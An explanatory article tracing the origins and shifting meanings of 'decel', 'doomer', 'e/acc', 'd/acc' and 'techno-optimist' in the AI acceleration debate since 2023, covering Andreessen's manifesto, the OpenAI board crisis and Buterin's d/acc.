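# "Decel", e/acc and d/acc: the labels of the AI optimist–doomer dispute since 2023

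## Where the words came from: e/acc, the manifesto and the OpenAI crisis

"Decel", "doomer", "e/acc", "d/acc" and "techno-optimist" are labels for positions in the dispute over how fast artificial intelligence (AI) should advance. A "decel", short for "decelerationist", wants AI or technology in general to advance more slowly. A "doomer" thinks advanced AI may well destroy or disempower humanity. Both labels are mostly derogatory. "E/acc" is short for "effective accelerationism", a movement that began on Twitter (now X) in 2022 and whose supporters want companies to develop AI as fast as possible. "D/acc" is a later alternative from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who favours speeding up technologies that protect people and spread power. A "techno-optimist" expects technology to do more good than harm, though since October 2023 the word has also identified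 supporters of Marc Andreessen's essay "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto".

That essay, "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" by the investor Marc Andreessen, came out on 16 October 2023. A month later the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned to the job within days. These two events brought "e/acc", "decel" and "doomer" to a wide public, though all three words were in use on Twitter months before the essay appeared.

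### From accelerationism to e/acc

The critic Benjamin Noys, who coined the term "accelerationism" more than a decade ago, defines it in *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (2025) as a cultural movement that embraces technology and abstract thinking to "punch through to a postcapitalist future". The movement had a left wing and a right wing. The central figure on the right was the British philosopher Nick Land, who saw capitalism as a force in its own right and thought people should intensify it. According to *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)*, an entry in the internet joke encyclopedia Know Your Meme, Twitter users had already sorted themselves into "left/acc", "right/acc" and "u/acc" (for "unconditional") before anyone wrote "e/acc", so the new name followed a pattern its first readers knew.

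Know Your Meme dates the earliest e/acc posts to 31 May and 1 June 2022, when a few pseudonymous users took credit for "inventing a new philosophy with the boys". On 31 May, one of them, Swarthy, published a newsletter that defined the idea and distinguished it from right accelerationism and effective altruism (EA). EA is a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, and part of it funds work on the risks of AI. In *Tech Strikes Back*, a winter 2024 essay in The New Atlantis, Nadia Asparouhova calls the name e/acc a jab at EA. She also reports that Beff Jezos, who announced the movement on Twitter, admitted the post was a bit of a "shitpost".

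The discussions behind the name began earlier. Early in the Covid pandemic, Beff Jezos and a handful of others, many of them engineers at large technology companies, talked late at night on Twitter Spaces, the site's voice-chat feature. diyhpl.us' *grimes v. e/acc* (2023) records Beff telling the musician Grimes in a Spaces session in March 2023, "This is where e/acc was born." The engineers were frustrated with their employers and, by Beff's account, with a culture that told them they were bad people for building powerful things. He wanted an ideology with engineers as its heroes. In December 2023, Forbes revealed that Beff was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google and had since founded a hardware startup.

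Beff's *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, posted in July 2022, starts from physics. Drawing on the work of the physicist Jeremy England, Beff argues that matter in a flow of energy tends to arrange itself to capture more of that energy and turn it into entropy. Life is one such arrangement. Evolution favours the arrangements that copy themselves best, and intelligence is the same adaptation on a shorter timescale. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" competing for resources, and markets move resources towards those that are useful to civilization as a whole. Beff concludes that capitalism is a form of intelligence.

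He opposes regulation for two reasons that follow from this picture. First, he argues that an economy is a chaotic system, that regulators see only part of it and work from crude models, and that a mistake at the top of a hierarchy spreads to everything beneath. Second, he borrows the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises in proportion to its variance in fitness, and concludes that rules narrowing what people may try slow adaptation. If nobody stops the process, it ends in what Beff calls the "technocapital singularity", and e/acc means having faith in the process and hastening the singularity's arrival. The beneficiary does not have to be human. E/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and Beff describes himself as a post-humanist who expects intelligence to leave biology behind in order to reach the stars.

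A reader replied under the post with a parable about a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the "will of the universe" is for her nutrients to return to the ecosystem. The objection seems to deserve an answer, and the notes don't contain one. Even if physics favours civilizations that use more energy, that is no reason to help it along. But the argument about regulators' ignorance doesn't depend on the thermodynamics, and it spread the most widely. Andreessen later made much the same case, drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek.

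The founders did not oppose all safety work. Asparouhova quotes Bayeslord, another pseudonymous founder, asking not to see "a single tweet" claiming that e/acc doesn't want people to work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what humans intend. Bayeslord instead wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose".

Events in 2023 gave e/acc's founders plenty of doomsayers to react against. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In May senior figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a Center for AI Safety statement on the risk of extinction. Asparouhova argues that e/acc grew as a reaction to the odd sight of technologists afraid of their own work, and that it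 reached many people who had nothing to do with AI. Investors, including Andreessen, began adding the tag to their profiles. The insults were also circulating by 3 March 2023, when Beff complained of a "decel psyop" in a conversation preserved in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023).

### The manifesto

Andreessen co-founded Netscape, an early web browser company, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). His manifesto has 15 parts and runs to about 5,200 words, only some of which are about AI. Jones (2023), who covered it for Fortune the day it appeared, highlighted the belief that humanity could grow to 50 billion people and settle other planets.

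In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argues that everything good comes from growth, which has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Because populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, he concludes that growth must come from technology. He considers free markets the best way to produce it because they use knowledge that no central planner has. Borrowing from Land, he calls the combination of technology and markets the "techno-capital machine", a spiral of falling prices and rising demand that need never end. He explicitly endorses accelerationism, which he defines as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development".

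This is recognisably e/acc's picture of markets and technology as one self-improving process, but Andreessen differs sharply on who it is for. He insists that the machine "works for us" and that humans will always be the masters of technology, whereas Beff had written fifteen months earlier that staying anchored to the human form was counter-productive.

Andreessen's central claim about AI is that slowing it down is morally wrong. He calls AI a "universal problem solver" that could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that it is "a form of murder" when people die because someone blocked the AI that would have saved them.

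The inference counts the deaths that delay would cause but not any that haste would cause, which is the number the two sides disagree about. Someone who expects advanced AI to be safe can accept that count, but not someone who gives even a modest probability to catastrophe. The examples also fall outside what the pause letter covered. It concerned training general systems more powerful than GPT-4, so a hospital could have kept using AI to read scans. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, made a similar point by asking who was calling for slower AI in medicine.

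Late in the essay, in a section titled "The Enemy", Andreessen writes that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. He describes a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life, and lists twelve names under which he says it has operated. The first is "existential risk", the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future, and the second is "sustainability". Others include "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". His further enemies include central planning, monopolies, credentialed experts and the precautionary principle, the rule that a new technology should wait until there is good evidence that it is safe. A researcher worried about extinction, a content moderator and an environmental campaigner have little in common, but all three could find their work among these enemies.

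Andreessen uses "deceleration" twice, once in the sentence about lives and once among the enemies, next to "de-growth" and "depopulation". His manifesto doesn't contain the terms "decel", "doomer", "e/acc" or "effective accelerationism".

The manifesto's link to e/acc is in its closing list of 56 "Patron Saints of Techno-Optimism", whose works Andreessen recommends in place of footnotes. Two pseudonymous Twitter accounts, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, come first and second because the list is alphabetical by first name and "@" sorts before letters. They appear alongside Adam Smith, Ada Lovelace and Nietzsche, and a reader who looked up the accounts would have found the movement.

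Reporters used the labels that Andreessen had left out. Vice reported that he was invoking an "obscure online ideology" called effective accelerationism, or e/acc. A 404 Media reporter accused him of fighting a strawman, and remarked that saying so would not stop anyone "from calling me a 'decel'". That was in October, so a journalist could already expect the insult a month before the OpenAI crisis. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) also reported that debates about AI safety "often cleave into two sides", with a separate camp of critics who thought both sides were selling hype.

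### The OpenAI crisis

Under OpenAI's unusual structure, the board of a non-profit controlled a company whose investors could earn only limited profits. On Friday 17 November 2023 that board dismissed Altman. It also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as board chair, and Brockman resigned in solidarity. Over the weekend investors and founders campaigned in public for Altman's return. The board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as chief executive, but Altman was reinstated within days. By 30 November, CJR's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) had likened the affair to a television satire.

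Outsiders did not know why the board had acted, and many used labels in place of an explanation. Andreessen posted "E/acc!" on the Saturday. Beff advised his followers to make sure their boards were "e/acc-friendly rather than EA-inclined". Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, raised the possibility of "some EA, decel, AI safety coup" (quoted in Roberts 2023, a Fortune newsletter of 20 November).

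### Explainers for outsiders

Several outlets explained the labels almost at once that weekend. Lichtenberg (2023), in *Billionaire 'techno-optimist' Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, published by Fortune on 19 November, explained "e/acc" and contrasted "accelerationists", who welcome AI, with "doomers", who fear it. The article does not use "decel". Lichtenberg acknowledged that the reasons for the dismissal were still unknown, but wrote that the tension between the two camps had been part of OpenAI's structure from the start. *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split* (The Economist, 2023) gave a similar account, calling the camps "doomers and boomers" and also describing the board's reasons as unclear.

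A day after the Fortune article, TechCrunch introduced "decel" in a piece titled "Effective accelerationism, doomers, decels, and how to flaunt your AI priors". By December CNBC was presenting the debate as "e/acc vs. decels". Its primer, which survives as NBC Chicago's *The techno-optimists and doomsdayers inside Silicon Valley's most dangerous AI debate*, defines decels as "supporters of AI deceleration" and links their views to the worries of OpenAI's former directors, but never mentions that the word is an insult.

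The primers were also imprecise about the history. CNBC dates the Silicon Valley debate between e/acc and decels to 2021, which might fit the late-night conversations but is too early for the name. It also reports that Andreessen called Verdon "the patron saint" of techno-optimism, but Verdon was one of 56 patron saints he named. City AM's *Inside the techno-optimist cult influencing OpenAI's Sam Altman* treats techno-optimism and e/acc as one movement, and so presents a 2022 remark by Altman in praise of techno-optimism as support for e/acc. Dazed (2023) had one of the better details, a tweet that Shear had written in August, three months before he briefly ran OpenAI. In it he called himself a doomer and also "basically e/acc on literally everything" except the attempt to build a human-level general AI.

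In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, Molly White, a critic of the technology industry, dates e/acc's entry into the mainstream to the OpenAI crisis. That seems right for the general public, although the manifesto had already brought it some attention in the technology press. Definitions got shorter as the terms spread. In February 2024 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* gave the pronunciation ("ee-ACK") and described e/acc as a push to move faster "with no limits". It named Andreessen as e/acc's exponent and attributed effective altruism to Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur convicted of fraud, who was a prominent donor to the movement but not its founder. In Canada a member of parliament asked a committee witness for a yes or no on effective accelerationism, which openparliament.ca's *On effective accelerationism, would you say yes or no?* records as the "mantra" that industry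 should regulate itself. In July 2024 Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* included "decel" as a name for someone who thinks AI and other new technologies are moving dangerously fast and "should be deliberately slowed down".

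## "Decel": what the insult meant and who was called one

The best early evidence for how accelerationists used "decel" is the Twitter Spaces conversation of 3 March 2023, in which Beff complained of a "decel psyop". The other speakers included Bayeslord, Andreessen and Amjad Masad, the head of the coding platform Replit. Diyhpl.us has preserved notes that someone typed, but they aren't a verbatim transcript, so the exact wording may be the typist's. The notes also have gaps, and some remarks have question marks in place of a speaker's name.

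Beff said e/acc was designed as "a memetic warfare weapon of positivity", meaning a set of ideas that would spread online and drive out gloomy ones. He called the gloom the "decel psyop", a supposed campaign of psychological manipulation. He said talented friends of his had become "doomerpilled" by reading too much on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, and that he had heard of suicides. He used "doomercel" for people he did not want in control of search engines, social media or ChatGPT.

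Masad used "decels" more loosely. He described them as typically rich people, isolated from the rest of society, who "don't allow free flow of information". He was delighted that a language model's weights (the numbers that make it work) had just leaked onto BitTorrent. His complaint therefore covered laboratories that kept their models private, including OpenAI, which was developing AI quickly.

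### The argument inside the insult

Beff argued that people want slowness because they want control. A growing economy keeps producing companies and technologies that nobody at the top chose, whereas a stagnant one leaves a fixed pie for someone to divide. People who want to do the dividing therefore need to slow things down, which they can only do by suppressing variety, and that takes central control. Beff concluded that deceleration and vying for control "are the same goal", which would make a call for caution a bid for power, whatever the person making it believes about the risks.

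The accusation predates the word "decel". *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) quotes an earlier critic who called work on beneficial AI a plot by America's financial elite, a "totalitarian solution" to a practically non-existent risk, and Luddism. Beff added a reason why the motive and the policy should go together.

Some ways of slowing AI do need central control. A laboratory is unlikely to stop training large models while its rivals continue, so a lasting pause probably needs someone who can stop all of them. The pause letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if laboratories would not stop voluntarily. Bayeslord mentioned proposals to license the training of models. He was also alarmed by a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which he paraphrased, loosely by his own admission, as recommending a global panopticon and a world government. Bostrom's argument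 applied only if some technologies would otherwise devastate civilization, but it understandably frightened a libertarian.

Slowing technology in general does not require a central authority, though. The dictionary entry for *decelerationist* on wiki.neonvagabond.xyz quotes a 2014 book by Jason Adams that applies the word to followers of the economist E. F. Schumacher. They hoped to slow economic and technological life through local democracy, and so make national and global structures irrelevant.

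People who want control don't always gain from slower AI development, either. A company with the leading model might well gain from a rule that kept competitors from catching up, but it might also gain from a race that only the richest companies can afford to run. Bayeslord acknowledged this in the same conversation, saying that if better models kept requiring much more computing power, the result would be an "intensification of centralization". In May 2025, Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* made the same charge against e/acc, arguing that a movement that tells people to surrender to technological inevitability can slide into authoritarian government.

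The inference about motive is the weakest part. Even if caution gives some people power, they may recommend it for other reasons, and their motives wouldn't show whether the risk is real. Beff went from "strongly correlated" to "the same goal" within a sentence. Similar reasoning would also discredit the speakers, since Andreessen invests in technology companies and Masad's company sells AI coding tools. When an unidentified speaker asked what decels were proposing, Bayeslord talked first about Bankman-Fried's disgrace and the embarrassment it had caused EA. He discussed licensing only after Masad asked about regulating GPUs, the chips used to train AI.

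People who used the word had a better argument that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Andreessen told the others that the main problem since the 1970s had been stagnation, and that people fight over shares when there is too little growth to go round. Another speaker, Anton, pointed out that most humans have lived in misery, with starvation and death in childbirth, and that technology had ended much of it. The manifesto's later claim that slowing AI will lead to deaths applies the same reasoning to the future. Delay does have victims, who are easy to overlook because nobody can name the people an earlier cure would have saved. Asparouhova's New Atlantis essay gives a related defence, that accelerationists feared public worries about the technology industry had become entrenched enough to snuff out technology itself.

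Some of the people they mocked agree with much of this. In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Émile Torres, a critic of both movements, compares Beff's slogan "deceleration is the real killer" with the work of William MacAskill, a co-founder of EA, who also considers technological stagnation a grave threat that could make extinction more likely. The two sides disagree much more about the danger from advanced AI than about the value of growth.

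### Three meanings

In its narrowest sense, "decel" means roughly what the Cambridge Dictionary says, someone who wants AI progress deliberately slowed. The dictionary's example, from a November 2023 TechCrunch article by Alex Wilhelm, is much milder than the insult. Wilhelm's decels "are still in favor of building new AI tech" and only want more care. That description is too mild for some decels. Torres mentions Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and a central figure on LessWrong, who has called for an outright ban.

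"Decel" can also mean, more broadly, someone who opposes technology or economic growth in general. Emanuel Maiberg, a co-founder of 404 Media, explained the word this way on the outlet's podcast in April 2025. He listed liberals, people worried about climate change, people who want to use less energy, and supporters of "degrowth", who want humanity to reduce its footprint on the planet.

In a still broader sense, a "decel" can be anyone who supports any rule on AI. Maiberg defined the word as a derogatory term for "anyone who stands in [accelerationists'] way". White had written in Citation Needed that accelerationists dismissed people who wanted guardrails as "doomers" or "decels".

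The label becomes misleading when a speaker switches between these meanings, whether by accident or on purpose. Suppose a legislator proposes that companies test large models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. An opponent calls her a decel because she supports a rule. The audience takes this to mean that she wants to slow AI, and the opponent then describes how bad it would be if growth stopped. But the tests might delay a release by a few weeks or not at all, and the legislator may be very keen on growth. The opponent has criticized her modest proposal for harms that would come from a much larger one.

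### "Doomer", "safetycel" and the echo of "incel"

"Doomer" and "decel" often appear together, but "doomer" describes a belief about what will happen, while "decel" describes a preference about what people should do. "P(doom)", shorthand for the probability someone gives to an AI catastrophe, was still familiar enough in October 2026 for Etzioni and Weld (2026) to define it in a glossary in *Etzioni on AI*. Someone with a high P(doom) may see no point in trying to slow the AI race because they think it is unstoppable. An illustrator who has never thought about extinction may want image generators halted because companies trained them on her drawings.

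"Safetycel" mocks people who work on AI safety or worry about it. They don't necessarily want slower progress either, and some work for the companies building AI fastest.

The ending of these words recalls "incel", short for "involuntary celibate", the name of an online subculture notorious for its hatred of women. Torres wrote that "decel" was "presumably" a play on it. Legost.in's later dictionary entry for *decel*, which reuses Wiktionary's data, presents the influence of "incel" as fact but doesn't quote anyone who used the word that way.

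The inference is plausible. Wiktionary traces the suffix *-cel* to the late 2010s and lists joking coinages such as "wordcel", for someone with a gift for words. Beff's "doomercel" must contain the suffix, because the "-cel" can't come from "doomer". But "decel" is also a natural shortening of "deceleration", so people could have coined it without thinking of incels. No founder of e/acc seems to have confirmed the pun.

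### Musk, the sceptics and the missing volunteers

Elon Musk does not fit the label neatly. On 3 March 2023 Beff praised him as a man who wanted to "accelerate to the stars" and had bought Twitter to fix the culture. On 29 March, *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that Musk had signed the pause letter. In July he announced his own AI company, xAI. In November Wilhelm named him as an example of a decel, while Torres listed xAI among the projects trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at most mental work.

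Musk did ask for AI to be slowed, so he fits the narrowest meaning of "decel", at least for the spring of 2023. He doesn't oppose technology or growth. An accelerationist might reply that he wanted rivals to wait while he caught up, which would make him the best example of someone urging caution to gain power. Critics had made a similar accusation years before, and *AI Risk Skepticism* answers that Musk gave $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before anyone accused him. The donation is some evidence that his worry was sincere, but it doesn't show why he signed a letter in 2023.

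The letter did not produce a pause. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported six months later that work was "still charging ahead", although the letter had made it more normal to express deep fears about AI, and governments had begun to act. "Decel" fits one of Musk's requests fairly well, but it is a poor description of Musk himself.

The label also fits poorly on critics who doubt that very powerful AI is near. Maréchal's *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (September 2026) calls the promise of imminent superintelligence "typical Silicon Valley speculative hype" and objects that public debate treats it as settled that societies can only adapt to AI. Someone who holds these views and wants regulation isn't trying to delay superintelligence, because she doesn't expect it soon, and she isn't a doomer either. She is a decel only if the word covers everyone who wants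 rules, in which case calling her one says little more than that accelerationists disagree with her.

Emmett Shear was willing to call himself a doomer, but nobody comparably prominent seems to have adopted "decel". A short personal essay, *e/acc towards what?*, comes closest to a reply from someone given the label. It says that e/acc supporters "call us 'decels'" and rejects the description. Its writer wants progress to become ten times faster but disagrees with e/acc about the goal. The essay also groups e/acc with the incels, as movements that attract young men looking for a community. Perhaps "doomer" was easier to adopt because it names a belief that a person can defend, while "decel" only describes someone who holds others back.

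### From the "decel president" to "clanker"

In early April 2025, as President Trump's new tariffs were about to take effect, 404 Media applied the insult to the accelerationists' own candidate in an article titled *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*. Maiberg said on the podcast that Andreessen, Musk and the investor David Sacks had backed Trump because they expected him to remove obstacles to AI. Trump had instead put up trade barriers, cut university funding and deported students for their politics, although AI depends on imported chips and foreign talent. Maiberg's colleague Jason Koebler argued that the tariffs were worse than ordinary regulation because a company can plan around a fixed rule but can't decide where to build a factory if the tariff may change the next day.

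This was a new use of the word, since Trump did not want technology slowed and 404 Media was judging him by the likely effect of his policies. The headline also covers only part of his record, because he could be a decel on trade and science but an accelerationist on AI regulation. A Tech Policy Press article linked the same administration to accelerationist thinkers. By December, The San Juan Daily Star's *From AI to chips, big tech is getting what it wants* (2025) was describing policies that let the industry "grow unfettered".

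By 2026, much of the name-calling about AI was happening elsewhere and used words other than "decel". In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities, written between November 2022 and June 2026. They used a language model to label posts as toxic if they were rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion, and checked its labels against human ones. In the 21 communities devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI, 30.0% of posts were toxic, compared with 4.4% in the four general AI communities. In the pro-AI communities, 67.2% of the toxic posts attacked people who oppose AI.

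The newer insults that Zhang and colleagues list are "clanker" for an AI system, "AI bro" for someone who promotes AI and "cogsucker" for someone attached to a chatbot. Two of the communities are named after "clanker" and "cogsucker", and none is named after "decel". This doesn't show that people had stopped using "decel", since it was a Twitter word and many of these communities argue about AI art. The newer words insult machines and the people who like them, and don't imply a view about the pace of progress.

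The study also bears on Beff's claim that slowing things down requires control from the top. It describes artists who alter their images to hinder AI training and volunteers who trap the programs that collect web pages in endless mazes of generated text. By July 2025, more than a million customers of the internet company Cloudflare had chosen to block such programs. No central authority ordered these efforts, though it is doubtful that they slow AI much.

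Beff's suspicion of cautious people has lasted better than the terms he used. In September 2026, *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) described Twitter users who once again called warnings about AI a "psyop", this time perhaps on behalf of large technology companies. Johnston accepts that well-funded groups promote concern about AI, but argues that industry insiders and political groups are spreading the accusation for their own reasons.

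Two months later, accelerationists and safety advocates signed the same statement against Anthropic, Dellinger reported in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic* (2026). They accused the company of using "safety branding" to win over investors and the public, and of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". Both charges resemble Beff's complaint about people who preach caution to gain power. But he had assumed that such people need the world to slow down, whereas the signatories accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first.

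## e/acc, d/acc and "techno-optimist" as profile labels

Accelerationists called other people "decels", but they chose "e/acc" for themselves and put it in their Twitter display names and biographies. Because a display name appears beside every post, readers see the writer's allegiance before they read any argument, and strangers on the same side can find each other. The tag could also help an investor's business, since founders who saw it might guess that the investor wouldn't ask many questions about AI risk. But anyone can easily add the tag, so it doesn't distinguish committed believers from people who liked the joke.

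### Who carried "e/acc"

By the summer of 2023, before the manifesto, Andreessen and Garry Tan, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, had the tag in their profiles. In her December 2023 essay *E/acc rising*, Santiago Cortés reported that many tagged accounts belonged to well-connected Silicon Valley figures, and many more to ordinary users who perhaps hoped to join them. Daniel Bashir, an engineer and an editor at the AI publication The Gradient, told her he had started noticing the tag on more and more profiles a few months earlier.

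The evidence that the tag spread is named examples and press reports like these. Santiago Cortés gives no count of tagged accounts. She reports that Beff's account had about 67,000 followers, but that is a poor measure of how many people used the tag, since critics and reporters presumably followed the account too.

Other Twitter users found the tags funny. One compared the people using them to "Tumblr girls playing with new genders", and another called the tags "pronouns for tech people". By late 2023 e/acc had at least seven variants with slightly different meanings. That September, someone proposed testing anyone who claimed to be Beff by asking them to "name 10 e/acc forks". A variant describes the person using it more exactly, but fewer readers know what it means.

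Ruby Justice Thelot, who teaches design and media theory, compared the tags to the college names that students put in their profiles. People want to associate themselves with something larger that reflects well on them, and e/acc also gave them a common enemy. Bashir was less sure that so many labels were useful, saying that people "can also just have opinions on things".

### Beff gets a name

*Who Is @BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?* (Baker-White, 2023), published by Forbes on 1 December 2023, identified Beff as Guillaume Verdon. Forbes first matched details that Beff had let slip about himself with public facts about Verdon. Catalin Grigoras, who directs the National Center for Media Forensics, then compared recordings of Beff and Verdon. He found that the speaker in one recording of Beff was 2,954,870 times more likely to be Verdon than anyone else. Verdon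 confirmed in an interview that the account was his.

Forbes justified naming Verdon by his growing influence. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and fears that it could kill everyone, thought Verdon's ideas were dangerous but still condemned the article, and wrote that he had seen no one defend it. Naming Verdon did let readers learn that he stood to gain from the faster AI that the movement he founded called for, because his company, Extropic, makes AI hardware. That is a reason to check his arguments carefully, though it doesn't refute them.

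Verdon began promoting Extropic, and a week later he appeared with Bayeslord on the Upstream podcast to tell his side of the story (*E36*, 2023). At the end of the month, Mollman (2023), in *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space*, still quoted him by his pseudonym, "Beff Jezos", in a Fortune headline.

### A joke or a movement?

The Forbes article also set off an argument about what e/acc was. Mike Solana, who runs the technology publication Pirate Wires, wrote that it wasn't a cult and in his opinion wasn't even a movement, "just a funny, technologically progressive meme". Mowshowitz called this gaslighting and argued that memes don't write several manifestos, treat everyone who disagrees as an enemy, demand that people declare a side or "put badges of loyalty into their bios".

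One of his readers replied that groups of people who share a meme do all of these things. The reader suggested that an idea could turn the people who hold it into rude fanatics without having created a movement yet. That seems right about the word "movement", but it doesn't help Solana much, because Mowshowitz was mainly objecting to how the people with the tag behaved.

The founders mixed joking and seriousness from the start. According to a press report reposted by Low (2023), they all used inside-joke pseudonyms but described their goals in "lofty, bombastic terms". Verdon told Baker-White that anyone creating an ideology in the age of social media has to design it to go viral, which fits his earlier talk of memetic warfare. Solana was right that e/acc was a meme, but Verdon had designed it to carry an ideology. People could use the tag to find allies and, because of the humour, say it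 was only a joke if someone asked them to defend Verdon's views on the future of humanity.

### What the tag revealed about belief

Many of them probably didn't hold those views. Mowshowitz describes Verdon as supporting actions he expects to kill all humans and as thinking the result would be good. He adds that, according to surveys, only "perhaps roughly 15%" of the people willing to put e/acc in their profiles endorse this position.

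Mowshowitz doesn't quote the question or say how many people answered. The wording matters because someone might accept that machines will eventually succeed humanity but be horrified by a machine that killed everyone now alive, and a question about the former would probably get more support. If the surveys ran on Twitter, the respondents were whoever happened to see them. Even so, the true figure would have to be several times higher than reported for the tag to reliably indicate that its owner shared the founder's most notorious belief. Mowshowitz thought that most people with the tag held one of the more reasonable positions it covered, and he urged them to state that position instead.

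Another reader objected that Mowshowitz had misread Verdon. According to this reader, Verdon thinks a world with more consciousness is worth more, and he trusts markets to favour AI that is good for civilization, so he doesn't expect faster AI to end in mass killing. If humans died out for some other reason, such as an asteroid, he would think it better for conscious machines to survive than nothing at all.

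Beff's 2022 notes support part of this. He writes that nobody needs to worry about "zombie" intelligences, highly capable systems with no inner experience, because conscious ones will outcompete them. Other readers asked for evidence, and one pointed out that neither side had much. If Beff is wrong about zombies, the process he wants to speed up could fill the universe with machines that experience nothing, which would be a disaster by his own standards. Even if he is right and the successors are conscious, we still don't know what will happen to the people alive during the changeover, which was Mowshowitz's worry.

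Eliezer Yudkowsky thought he and Verdon had little to debate, because they seemed to agree about what different actions would lead to and disagree only about whether those outcomes were good. If the reader is right, they also disagree about what the outcomes would be.

### Two kinds of techno-optimist

"Techno-optimist" has a similar problem, because some of the people who best fit it rejected the manifesto that made it a profile label. Six weeks after Andreessen's manifesto, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin published a reply with a deliberately similar title, *My techno-optimism* (2023). Fortune (2023) covered it as a 10,000-word response to Andreessen.

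Buterin has a techno-optimist's outlook. He points to a chart of life expectancy on which the world wars and great famines are dips in an enormous rise. He thinks delaying technology by even a decade is incredibly harmful, and is "very uneasy" about arguments for slowing it down. He also complains that American drug regulators are far too slow.

He disagrees with Andreessen about why things improve, though. He argues that the ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and that solar panels became cheap because decades of worry about the climate led engineers, companies and governments to work on them. In his view, people chose these directions deliberately, and the "techno-capital machine" would not have produced the same results automatically. He also thinks AI differs from earlier inventions because it is a new type of mind that may overtake ours. He cites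 a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers gave, on average, a 5–10% chance that AI would kill everyone.

Mowshowitz described himself, Yudkowsky and almost everyone else worried about extinction from AI as far more enthusiastic than most people about nuclear power and most other technologies, but called the manifesto's position a strawman. He welcomed Buterin's version of techno-optimism as a promising way forward. A reporter who calls someone a techno-optimist may therefore mean the outlook, which would include all three men, or support for Andreessen, which would exclude them. City AM's article on Altman conflated the two meanings.

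### What the "d" stands for

Buterin called his own philosophy "d/acc". It is the best-known rival to e/acc, whose name mocks effective altruism (EA). He wrote that the "d" can stand for many things, particularly defence, decentralization, democracy and differential. "Differential" refers to the order in which technologies arrive. If vaccines that people can make in a few weeks come before the tools for engineering a plague, the tools do less damage, so it makes sense to speed up the vaccines. Buterin says he took this idea from effective altruists, who call it differential technology development, and he describes d/acc as partly "a re-branding" of it.

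The emphasis on a link between defence and democracy is Buterin's own. He argues that people need a strong protector where attacking is easy, and that protector tends to end up in charge, while small communities can look after themselves where defending is easy. His favourite example is Switzerland, which is mountainous and leaves much power to its cantons. He contrasts it with the flat Eurasian steppes, which he calls the opposite of a governance utopia. These cases are hand-picked, and mountains can also protect warlords. But the argument gives d/acc a reason to want both decentralization and safety, which many people assume must be traded off against each other.

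He sorts defensive technologies into four areas. In the first, physical infrastructure, he wants tools that let people live comfortably without long supply chains, because most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains, not from the blasts. In biology he wants air filters, wastewater tests for viruses, ultraviolet light that disinfects indoor air, and open-source vaccines that people could take as a nasal spray within a month of an outbreak.

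The other two areas concern information. "Cyber defence" covers cases where everyone agrees who the attacker is, such as a hacker emptying someone's account. Buterin's examples include secure chips in phones and zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that would let someone prove she is a citizen of a country without revealing who she is. "Info defence" covers cases where people disagree about who is at fault, as with misinformation. For these he favours prediction markets and Community Notes, the Twitter feature that displays corrections approved by users from across the political spectrum. He admits that the word "defence" fits some of these tools poorly, because they mostly help well-meaning people agree.

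Buterin tells accelerationists that d/acc is "a subspecies of e/acc" but much more selective. He wants people to choose which technologies to speed up. He is particularly doubtful about e/acc's enthusiasm for weapons because it seems to him to rely on the strongest power always being one of the good guys.

He also thinks "pause AI" gives developers nothing to do. E/acc supporters tell them they are already heroes, which is understandably appealing, while AI safety advocates mostly tell them to stop. The d/acc message is to build profitable things but choose them carefully. As for superintelligence, he hopes people will gradually merge with AI, through brain-computer interfaces and eventually perhaps by uploading their minds, so that humans don't end up as pets.

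### Can anyone separate defence from offence?

Buterin concedes that technologies can't be sorted perfectly into offensive and defensive, and that some could be both. Nuclear weapons favour attackers, for instance, but nuclear power favours neither side. He compares "defence" to "freedom", a principle people keep even though they argue about borderline cases.

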